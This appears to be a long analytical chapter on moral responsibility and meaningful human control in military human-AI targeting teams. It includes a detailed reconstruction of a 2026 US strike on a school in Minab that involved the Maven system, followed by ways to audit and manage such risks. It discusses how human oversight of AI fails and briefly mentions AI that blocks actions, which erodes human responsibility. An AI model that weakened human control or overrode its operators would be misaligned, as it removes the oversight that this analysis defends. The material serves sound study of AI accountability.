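Suppose everyone involved in the bakery strike had behaved well. The supplier tests its software thoroughly, but no feasible test would have revealed that it confuses bakeries with depots. The procurement office passes on every known warning, and the colonel sets no quota. The officer opens the video and sees lorries at night unloading sacks that could hold explosives. The officer asks for a second source, and an informer honestly but wrongly reports that the building is a depot. The officer approves the strike, which kills twelve people.

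The strike leaves a responsibility gap because nobody did anything that clearly deserves blame. But the log lists the officer as having approved it. An inquiry finds that the software performed within its specification, and the families want to know who authorised the strike. The officer loses their career, so the same strike also produces a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for the outcome of a decision shared with a machine.

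When a human-machine team causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves the blame (a responsibility gap), yet a person can still receive it (a moral crumple zone). Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons, which he thought were unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who would have to answer for them.

In the earlier version, with the quota and the lost warning, several people were at fault, so there was no gap. Blaming only the officer would still have created a crumple zone. A rule that names one responsible person for every strike could therefore make matters worse, unless that person also has real control.

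### What meaningful human control requires

*Meaningful human control* is enough control over a system for a person to be fairly held responsible for what it does. The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and its exact conditions are disputed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person can help cause an attack without having the kind of control that responsibility requires.

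According to a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who consciously settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of their decision and cannot blame it for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from this theory, extend the process to include machines, and propose two necessary conditions.

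The first is *tracking*, which requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is how the system would respond if the facts were different. It should register children at the target if and only if they are there. If their presence gave a commander a moral reason to call off the attack, the system's behaviour should change too.

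A system can give right answers and still fail this test. In one well-known case, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of its pictures of wolves had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Target software that relies on night deliveries has the same flaw, since it would label the building a depot whether the lorries carried shells or flour.

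The second condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

An officer who has time to open the video can supply the tracking that the software lacks, because the officer would see the flour and call off the strike. Seventeen seconds is usually too short for that, so the officer and the software together fail the first condition. If the officer does not know how the software goes wrong, they also fail the second condition, unless somebody else in the chain knows and accepts responsibility.

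The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who might be an engineer far from the strike. The tracking condition does not settle whose reasons count when the commander, the designer and the legislature disagree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system could be under meaningful human control and still serve an evil purpose.

Researchers in engineering, design and philosophy later turned the two conditions into four properties that developers can work on. Here is what these properties might mean for the officer with the target list.

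| Property | What it would require here |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of use, with moral as well as technical limits, and stays within it | The software proposes no targets in districts where the record of protected sites is out of date |
| People and AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | The officer knows that the label rests on night traffic, and the software limits the list to what an officer can check |
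| People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility | The officer has time, access to the video and freedom to reject entries without penalty |
| Clear links connect the AI's actions to people who know they are responsible | Records show who approved the update, the pace and the strike, and each of them understood this at the time |

The officer's job fails the third property most clearly. It requires that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and that their authority should not exceed their ability:

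*responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability*

Suppose the officer may reject any of 500 entries but has time to check only 50. If the officer has to answer for all 500, they are responsible for ten times as many entries as they can check. The colonel could either take responsibility for the 450 that nobody will check or cut the list to 50, and might well cut the list when faced with that choice.

More help from the software does not always solve this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma in which software blocks actions it classes as unsafe. This can prevent harm, but it can also undermine the genuine moral responsibility that was the reason for having a human overseer, who has little left to decide if only one option remains.

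The log entry satisfies only part of the fourth property. It lets investigators trace the strike to the officer, but the property also requires that people understand their responsibility when they make the decision. A developer who changes the order of the list might not realise that this affects which buildings officers strike.

The properties were proposed as necessary but not sufficient, and each as a matter of degree. The examples given were automated vehicles and hiring software, so an army would still have to decide how much of each property is enough for targeting.

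### The argument over "teammate"

Defenders of the word "teammate" think it captures real interdependence. The software in the earlier example warned about the aid convoy and took over half the job, which a hammer does not do for a carpenter. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that it is risky, and perhaps negligent, to treat an opaque and unpredictable system as a simple tool. He argues that people will handle AI systems more carefully if they view them as collaborators, though he does not claim that the systems are agents.

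Critics worry that the word "teammate" invites the wrong kind of trust. Wood himself draws on Malle and Ullman, who distinguish *performance trust*, the belief that someone is capable and reliable, from *moral trust*, the belief that they are sincere and ethical. Testing can justify performance trust in software, but an officer who thinks of the software as a colleague may trust it in both ways, as they would a good colleague, and assume that it would mention a nearby clinic because it cares about the patients.

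Soldiers can also become attached to machines. Wood cites a 2009 news story about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Another soldier wept when he brought a damaged robot in for repair. These robots were simple by today's standards, so dropping the word "teammate" would probably not prevent such attachment.

The other objection is that "teammate" hides who has authority. According to the summary of a talk, *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, descriptions of robots working alongside people stress fluid cooperation and shared control, but accountability is more complicated in practice. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* explains part of the difficulty. An AI system that fills a human role takes over only the person's tasks, because it cannot take responsibility.

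If a targeting cell of five people replaces one analyst with software, it may do as much work as before, but only the four remaining people can be held responsible for it. They take on the analyst's responsibility, possibly without noticing. The word "teammate" therefore fairly describes how the work gets done but is misleading about who is responsible for it. Armed forces could reasonably keep the word if their orders also stated who may approve a target, who may reject it and who must stop the software when it goes wrong.

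### People as handlers

Wood proposes a different model, in which people are *handlers* of AI systems, like soldiers who handle combat dogs. Even a well-trained, reliable dog can do something its handler did not want. The handler cannot see how the dog's mind works but learns when it is likely to misbehave, decides when to take it off the leash, and is responsible for the result. Wood thinks this kind of familiarity also matters more than transparency with AI.

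He prefers this comparison to one with child soldiers, because that raises separate moral problems and suggests too much unpredictability. He also prefers it to the *centaur*, a popular image in military writing for a person and a machine fused together, because that obscures the machine's ability to do things its operator did not intend.

Under this model, handlers would be present while developers trained the system, and would try to trick or break it to learn how it fails. An army therefore could not simply buy a finished system and hand it to a crew. In the field, handlers could refuse to use the system if they thought it would endanger civilians. Afterwards, they would help find faults and have a say in retraining.

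Wood also sets out where the analogy fails:

- **Scale.** A dog makes its own mistakes, while a fault in networked AI can spread to many weapons at once.
- **Causes.** Fear or frenzy can make a dog misbehave. AI fails because of things like bad data, programming errors or enemy interference, so the warning signs are different.
- **Meaning.** A dog's mistake usually belongs to a particular situation, but an AI system's mistake may be a sign of a much wider fault.
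- **Attachment.** Armies want soldiers to be willing to sacrifice machines. Wood suggests keeping the AI program and moving it between vehicles, so that the handler can lose the vehicle without losing the familiar partner.
- **Sincerity.** A dog can show sincere loyalty, but it is unclear how an AI system could.

The model suits a robot with a small, permanent crew much better than it suits a target list. Wood hopes that experience will give handlers reliable "gut feelings", but an officer whose software keeps changing and who gets no feedback on strikes has little chance to develop them.

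Wood thinks the model helps with responsibility gaps because it makes clear who answers for the system. Holding handlers responsible would be fair if they had the training, time and authority he describes. An army that gave officers the title of handler without these would create a moral crumple zone. Wood presents the approach as a sketch and leaves the technical and institutional details to later work.

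### When the choice comes from the interaction

The handler model still assumes that a person with a will of their own directs the machine. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, questions how separate the person and the machine are. She defines human agency as the ability to make choices and act, and argues that working with AI produces *distributed agency*, which emerges from the interaction between person and machine and belongs to neither alone.

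Suppose the software reduces 10,000 buildings to a ranked list of 40, and the officer approves the third, the bakery. The software did not order the strike, but the officer would never have considered the bakery without the list. With a different ranking, or another ten minutes, the officer might have chosen something else. There is therefore no good answer to whether the officer or the software "really" chose the bakery.

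Bode places human-machine arrangements on a spectrum, with more room for human agency at one end and more for machine agency at the other. Time pressure, data overload and automation bias push them towards the machine end. She thinks this shift may matter less for processing data than for nominating targets. She also criticises US and British military documents for assuming a neat hierarchy between people and their tools.

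The software can influence a choice without being able to answer for it, just as a misleading map can, so its influence alone is no reason to blame it. Even so, the person who clicked "approve" may not be the one most at fault. An investigation should also look at whoever set the pace, chose how to rank the buildings and decided what the screen would show, because they shaped the choice, usually with more time to think than the officer had.

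Organisations may use distributed agency as an excuse, saying that a strike came from the system as a whole and so was nobody's fault. Bode does not want this, and calls for armed forces to map where their arrangements lie on the spectrum, decide which are acceptable and write guidelines for them. She doesn't say how to measure a position on the spectrum, but an army could try showing similar officers the same buildings in different orders. If the officers mostly approved whatever came first, the people who designed the ranking would bear a great deal of responsibility.

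## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The case closely resembles the bakery example because both the software and several groups of reviewers worked from a military record that was years out of date.

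The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March but has not published it, and US officials have said little on the record. The most detailed public account comes from officials who described the investigation's findings to Bloomberg for a report in September. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* and Hindustan Times both summarise that report. A UN fact-finding mission also published its findings in September.

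### How a naval building became a school

The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Satellite images that Human Rights Watch (2026) examined show that an inner wall went up between February and September 2016, separating the school from the rest of the compound. The school also got its own entrance, without a security post. A video filmed just after the attack clearly shows the lines of a football pitch, a volleyball net and brightly painted walls. The school had a website and was active on social media.

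An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst entered the observation in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the observation never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which still listed a naval facility.

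That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs it and is supposed to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, so stale records were a problem long before the military had language models.

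The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. Their age explains less than it seems to, because images from about 2019 should still have shown the wall, which was complete by September 2016. But the wall would look significant only next to an older picture without it, so a reviewer who saw a single picture, already labelled as a naval building, would have missed its significance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes specialists who make this kind of comparison, and reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked them to.

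### From the database to the strike

The US military planned its opening attack with the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface. Staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, which Semafor reports can reduce hours or days of work to minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

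Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did within Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows that Claude or any other part of Maven first proposed the school, which the military had listed in its files as a naval building for years.

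If Claude drafted legal justifications, it could have made the old record more convincing. A model told that a building is an active naval facility can write a valid argument that it is a military objective. A lawyer who checks the reasoning will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the premise.

The preparation was also rushed. According to officials cited by Bloomberg, the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before it. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. According to press reports of a preliminary military inquiry in March, Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates for the school from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. People familiar with the matter separately told The Washington Post (2026) that the error was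 probably in the intelligence on the target list.

The target then went to intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who prepare targets for attack), lawyers and commanders. The officials Bloomberg cited said that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout, and the commanders approved the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, and nothing in the reporting contradicts him. Human approval did not protect the school because the people who gave it believed the record.

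Two checks might have come from outside this chain. Central Command had a team for reducing civilian harm, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. The other check, target vetting, is an optional procedure that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

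Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, while Just Security describes three strikes. Amnesty International found that guided weapons also hit 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound. President Trump initially blamed Iran, but the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces were responsible, and an official gave Associated Press (2026) a similar account.

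### How many people died

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 175. Amnesty gives 156, including more than 120 children. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission attributed 178 deaths to two American attacks. Of those, 22 were at a sports hall in the town of Lamerd, which also leaves 156 for Minab. The United States denies carrying out the Lamerd attack.

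Iranian state media put the toll at 168. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave the same number in March but called it a reported figure (OHCHR, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026). Klare gives more than 170. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives the highest count, at least 175.

The counts of children are closer together. Bloomberg reports 123, and Iranian officials report about 120. Military Times reports more than 100 under 12, which is consistent with either figure.

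### Negligent or reckless

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base, but it did not find that they knew it was a school. It reported the view of civil society organisations that the most likely explanation was a failure to verify the target, including reliance on old intelligence. The mission itself called the failure to identify the building as a school "beyond mere negligence". *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the relevant passages.

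The UN mission's legal conclusion was that the United States had acted recklessly. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes it as finding that the forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which reviewers were confident at every stage, because reviewers who were sure the building was military would not have been aware of much risk, even if they should have been.

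Both accounts could be right if they describe different people. The reviewers may have been confident while others in the same organisation knew that its records were unreliable. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the target database in 2020, and one analyst knew about this particular site. Together, what these people knew makes a strong case that the state failed in its duty of precaution, but a weaker case against any individual reviewer, who may not have known what either the GAO or the analyst knew.

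Reuters also reports the UN mission's claim that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. This claim does not appear in the summaries of the Pentagon inquiry. It could be true along with the stale record, since the commander might have been expected anywhere in the old compound. But if planners had new information about where the commander was that morning, they had a reason to look at the site again shortly before the strike, and the outdated database is a weaker excuse.

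The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. In June, President Trump had said that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, which does not rebut a finding of recklessness. Human Rights Watch (2026) had made a similar point in March, arguing that the reported findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake" because the military still had to take all feasible precautions.

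### Who was supposed to notice

Officials cited by Bloomberg said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Both statements can be true. Maven displays new satellite images and drone video alongside older records, so a user could easily assume that it compares them and warns users when they don't match. Palantir may have built exactly what the Pentagon ordered, which did not include such a comparison. Its reply describes what the company thought its job was, but doesn't establish whether anyone had explained this to the officers using Maven. An integrator, the go-between for developers and users described earlier, could have explained it in one sentence.

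The staff were not the only ones who could reasonably think that someone else had checked:

- The analyst had recorded the change in 2019 and may have assumed that the note would reach the people who needed it.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency maintained the database. Asked about the flaws, a spokesperson referred to the thorough work of its assigned analysts.
- The imagery specialists, targeteers and lawyers each received a target that other specialists had already accepted.
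- The commanders received one that had passed all of these reviews.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the programme from which the system grew, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He seems right that the command should answer for the strike, since it decided to attack and could have demanded a new review of the intelligence. But this doesn't fully explain why nobody demanded one. Shanahan partly blames the decline of targeting as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts.

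An army can fix this kind of confusion fairly easily by naming one person for each target who is responsible for checking that its record is still accurate, though that person would also need enough time to check.

### How long a proper check would take

A quick check might involve opening a recent satellite picture and looking up the location on a public map. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 person-hours. A thorough check might compare images from several years, study who comes and goes, and look for a second source. At two hours per target, that would take 2,000 person-hours.

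The table shows how long this would take if the reviewers worked 12 hours a day and did nothing else. Central Command's civilian-harm team had ten people before the cuts and one afterwards.

| Check | One reviewer | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes per target | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| Two hours per target | 167 days | 17 days |

The old team could have given every target a quick look in the few days available, but its one remaining member could not. Neither could have checked every target thoroughly. Doing that in four days would have taken about 42 people, which is a lot for one headquarters in the last days before a war but possible for the US military.

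The deadline is therefore only a partial excuse. Four people working for four days could have done the quick check, and it would probably have been enough in this case because the school had a website, a wall and its own entrance. The other reviewers' time was no substitute for this check, because they could all have spent it reading the same wrong label. That would be true even if five of them had each given every target ten minutes, for a total of 833 person-hours.

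The calculation overstates the work because it treats every target as new. Armies prepare files on possible targets long before a war, and many of the 1,000 were probably already in such files, as the Minab site was. For those, staff would only have needed to check what had changed. However, a target whose file looks complete is easier to approve without checking, even though older files are more likely to be wrong.

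A staff could save much of the time by choosing which targets to check. If a tenth of the targets had records more than a few years old or stood close to homes, checking each of those 100 for two hours would take 200 person-hours. Ten people could finish in under two days, while one person would need about 17.

### Were people and old data to blame?

Many officials and experts doubt that AI caused the error. Officials told The New York Times in March that it was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a common kind of human mistake. Former military officials told Semafor the same. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly gone to the coordinates they were given, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

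Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, makes the argument most fully, comparing Minab with two earlier American strikes: the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital and an August 2021 strike in Kabul that hit misidentified people and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. She attributes both to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts in line with existing beliefs. The operators took ambiguous information as proof that they had found a legitimate target. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

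Crootof argues that the common cause is a poor process for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon had begun to improve that process with a 2022 action plan, a formal policy and about 166 new staff, but under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth it scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Bloomberg later reported that Central Command's team had shrunk to one person, which supports her on this point. Even a full team might not have examined the school, since ten people would still have had to choose among 1,000 targets.

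The comparison shows that armies can make this kind of mistake without AI. It cannot show that AI made no difference at Minab, and Crootof does not claim that it does. She argues that AI can magnify human errors by letting staff attack more targets faster and with too much confidence. She wrote in April, five months before Bloomberg reported that staff had relied on Maven to catch old data.

Operators at Kunduz and Kabul misread the information they had, whereas reviewers at Minab had a clear but wrong label and little that contradicted it. Training people to resist confirmation bias might have helped in the Afghan cases, but at Minab it would have helped only if it had led someone to find newer evidence.

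Without Maven, the school could still have been on the target list, because the wrong label was already in the database and the United States was attacking the base next door. But planners would probably have prepared fewer targets for the first day, and might have left out a minor building or reached it later. They also could not have expected the software to catch the mistake. So AI probably contributed through the pace of the work and staff's trust in the software. There is no good evidence that AI mistook the school for a naval building.

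Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. This figure often comes up in the debate, but it has little bearing on the Minab strike because people had labelled the site years earlier, and the software did not find the school in a satellite picture. Even a perfect image classifier would not have helped unless somebody had used it to recheck old records.

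Some politicians have attributed more to AI than the reporting supports. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes a letter to the president from two senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia. They list the strike as an example of AI misuse and ask whether the military killed schoolchildren on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". "Misuse" may be fair if staff relied on software for a check it did not perform, but the reporting does not describe a chatbot advising anyone to attack the school.

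Crootof also objects that such mistakes have few legal consequences. If nobody acted wilfully, nobody is criminally liable, and victims have no right to compensation for an accident of war. She thinks the criminal standard is appropriate but wants a separate way to compensate civilians, partly because paying for accidents would give armed forces a reason to prevent them. In this case her argument has some force whichever side is right about AI, since the families' loss is the same whatever part of the process failed.

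### What changed afterwards

After the attack, Palantir built new tools for Maven. A source told Bloomberg that the tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some Central Command staff had thought Maven already did something close to this.

In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm at its Tampa headquarters, with technical experts and some foreign allies, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There is no sign that it has restored the civilian-harm team or made target vetting compulsory. The wider Pentagon has announced an initiative on AI agents. Some targeting experts hope that better-connected databases and more AI will reduce errors. They suggest, for example, that software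 could check each target against services like Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

The investigation has moved slowly. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon held up a review of the intelligence. By October, officials were saying that the main report had been nearly complete for months, while advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November elections. It does not appear to have been released since. The House version of the annual defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after the investigation is complete to submit the report to the House Armed Services Committee, so the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what members should ask defence officials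 about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians.

An automatic check against public maps would probably have caught the Minab error, and it could make careful human review feasible. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 8 of them along with 5% of the sound targets, or about 50. Reviewers then have 58 cases. At two hours each, these take 116 person-hours, or one 12-hour day for ten people. To find the same mistakes without the software, they would have to check all 1,000 targets, which would take 17 days.

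The other two wrong targets would be labelled as having passed the check, which could make reviewers complacent about them. Commanders might also use the time saved to approve more targets. If they doubled the list to 2,000 and the rates stayed the same, four wrong targets would get through instead of two.

The check also has to use information from outside the targeting system. At Minab, software that compared the target list with the database that produced it would have found no mismatch, so a match with the military record proves little. Public maps are more independent, but they have gaps and an enemy could mark a depot on them as a school, so a mismatch is only a reason to look again.

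An analyst had noticed seven years earlier that the site had changed and had written it down, so the military did not need AI to discover the change. A simple link that sent the analyst's note to whoever maintained the target database might have been enough, provided somebody there had the job of reading it and the authority to take the building off the list.

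## How the risks can be managed

Some faults in a human-machine team, such as a missing database link, are easy to fix once somebody has noticed them. Most are harder to manage because nobody has noticed them yet, so an armed force has to decide where to look and how much time to spend looking.

### Auditing the team as a unit

Taddeo and colleagues make eight recommendations for dealing with the predictability problem. Besides their central proposal to govern the team as a unit, they want governments to:

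- agree on shared standards for how to put such teams together
- certify how predictable AI systems are, on top of the usual requirements for trustworthy AI
- audit the teams
- count unpredictability among the costs when deciding whether to use a team, including its possible effects on human rights and democratic values
- assess the risk with a version of ALARP, the British safety rule that an organisation must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable"
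- add further policy, guidance and training, because the risk assessment will not be enough by itself.

In their view, the greater the impact of the decisions a system supports, the more care its designers, builders and users should take, and the less risk they should accept. The same image classifier would therefore need to meet a stricter standard for choosing targets than for counting lorries in a depot.

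An audit of the team that reviews the target list could borrow a technique from airports, where software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into a luggage X-ray to see whether the screener notices. The auditor would plant 20 false depots and 20 real ones in the list and block them all from reaching a weapon. If the officer rejected 4 of the false depots and 1 of the real ones, the estimates of *d* and *f* would be 20% and 5%. With only 20 false entries, though, the true value of *d* could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so the auditor would have to repeat the test over several months, and start again after a major update.

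Certifying the software is easier but covers less. Tsolova (2024), of the industry body techUK, relays a recommendation that Britain accredit AI systems used in intelligence assessment. The models would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of known bias. Each agency would check whether a system suited its problem, and the accreditation programme would certify the agency's method of checking. This is sensible, but officers could still approve everything on the screen even if both the model and the checking method were certified.

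### An ALARP judgement

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British workplace safety. In a 1949 case about the death of a miner, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave the risk alone only if these are grossly disproportionate to it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers could show that advanced AI is safe, describes risk assessment as combining the probability of a hazard with its severity.

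Suppose a headquarters has a list of 1,000 buildings to strike, and 10 of them are civilian buildings with outdated labels. Striking one of those 10 would kill 12 people on average, so without further checks, the expected toll is 120 deaths.

The automatic comparison with public maps from the Minab example would flag 58 targets, including 8 of these 10, and ten reviewers could check all 58 in a day. This would prevent 96 expected deaths with very little effort, so ALARP clearly requires it.

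The harder question is whether to spend two hours on each of the other 942 targets as well. Suppose this full check would catch the last two mistakes and prevent 24 deaths. It would take 1,884 person-hours, or about 80 hours of work for each life saved, which is little by any civil standard. The delay is the greater concern, because ten reviewers would need 16 days. If the headquarters' own side lost two soldiers for each day of waiting, about 30 would die to save 24 people. That is more, but not grossly more, so ALARP would still require the check, preferably with more reviewers, since forty could finish in four days.

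The answer depends heavily on how many labels are wrong.

| Wrong labels per 1,000 | Deaths the full check prevents | Deaths from the delay | Does ALARP require the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | About 30 | Probably not |
| 10 | 24 | About 30 | Yes |
| 50 | 120 | About 30 | Yes, easily |

The headquarters does not know which row of the table describes its situation. If it checked 100 targets at random and found no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 30 per 1,000. That result would rule out the bottom row but not the other two. To show that the rate was below 1 per 1,000, the headquarters would have to check about 3,000 targets without finding a mistake, which is three times as many targets as there are.

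Sampling also finds only the mistakes that exist now. A model update next month might introduce a new kind, and nobody can put a probability on a mistake they have not imagined. Taddeo and colleagues accept that, for this reason, ALARP can't identify all the risks. The best response is probably to start with measures worth having at any plausible error rate. The map comparison is clearly one of these, because even at 1 wrong label per 1,000 it prevents about ten deaths for a day's delay.

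Extreme severity is also a problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite, and suggests that ALARP eases the problem. I doubt it does, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss.

A flat ban on some uses of software that advises on nuclear weapons is easier to defend than a risk calculation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable.

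Reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) also doesn't make an unlawful strike lawful. An officer who has good reason to think a building is a bakery must stop the strike, whatever the consequences of the delay.

### Two ways to look for faults in advance

ALARP helps a staff choose between safeguards, but somebody first has to work out what could go wrong. Two methods from safety engineering and human factors do this in very different ways.

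*System-theoretic process analysis*, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. They then ask how each control action, such as an officer's approval of a target, could be unsafe.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
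|---|---|
| The officer does not take it when needed | A real missile launcher stays on hold and fires |
| The officer takes it when it is unsafe | The building is a bakery |
| The officer takes it too early or too late | The approval comes before the morning's images |
| It stays in force too long | A family moves into the building after the approval, and nobody withdraws it |

Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. The officer might approve the bakery because the register calls it a depot and no information about its current use reaches whoever keeps the register. The analysts can turn that into requirements that every entry show when somebody last confirmed it, that approvals lapse after 12 hours, and that a note about a site go to the register's keeper. Such an analysis could well have found the broken link at Minab.

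The method would miss anything that was not on the diagram. If analysts draw the diagram from official procedures, it will not include the staff who quietly go back to paper maps. The method also gives no likelihoods, so it can produce a long list of unsafe actions without indicating which to fix first.

Cognitive work analysis starts from what the work demands. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) recommends it because most models of automation describe one person with one machine, while military operations involve many teams and machines, poor maps, broken communications and an enemy who adds to the confusion. Whether a person or a machine is better at a task then depends on the circumstances. For example, software may usually read images better than an officer, but not when smoke obscures the view and the officer has just spoken to a patrol.

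For the target review, analysts would watch and interview the staff to map the purposes of the work, the information it needs, and everyone who could supply that information. They might find four ways to learn what a building is used for: drone video, radio intercepts, public maps and the officer who deals with aid agencies. The aid officer knows which bakeries supply the refugee camps but cannot see the target list. The analysis would also show that the radio analyst could take over some identifications if cloud blocked the video. A designer could then give the aid officer and the radio analyst access to the list and let them put an entry on hold.

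This method is less likely to reveal an approval that stays in force too long, because it does not include a systematic search for unsafe actions. It shows many possible ways to organise the work but not which are safe, and the observation takes time. The paper supports its case with field studies in hospitals, emergency services and the armed forces, where people stepped into each other's roles as conditions changed. Those were human teams, so it is not yet known how well machines can join in.

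A staff with time for both methods could map the work first and then examine the chosen arrangement for unsafe actions. Only tests of the classifier can reveal that it mistakes night deliveries of flour for ammunition, though the staff could use either method to explain to the testers why bakeries matter.

### What official guidance asks for

The human-factors annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a fictional operator who flies explosive drones at armoured vehicles. Jamming often cuts her link in the last seconds of an attack. Her new drone can finish the attack alone once she switches on its autonomous mode and confirms a target. Its software cannot tell friend from foe because both sides use similar vehicles, so she keeps the mode off while flying over her own troops.

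After a colleague loses the link to a manually flown drone, an operator decides to use the autonomous mode. Her video cuts out several hundred metres from the target. A teammate watching another drone's feed tells her the vehicle has stopped, and her next drone is already waiting.

The annex traces the AI's good and bad effects on the task, the operator, the team and the wider organisation. The AI can steer the drone faster than the operator can, but dust may confuse it and nobody can call it off. Extra information lightens her workload, but if the link fails, she has to work out whether the drone is jammed, broken or still on its way. She may then call other units for help and distract them.

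Since she cannot intervene at that point, the annex proposes a "human-before-the-loop" approach, in which, before the flight, commanders set the rules of engagement and decide what the drone will do if it loses its link. Operators also need to learn whether a drone that loses its target will look for the same vehicle or pick another, and they need to retrain when a new version behaves differently.

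These questions are useful, and the annex recommends that engineers, risk assessors, lawyers and users consider them throughout the design. But the annex is a teaching case. It does not specify the minimum evidence needed to field the drone, and the successful hit in the story does not show that the operator chose well.

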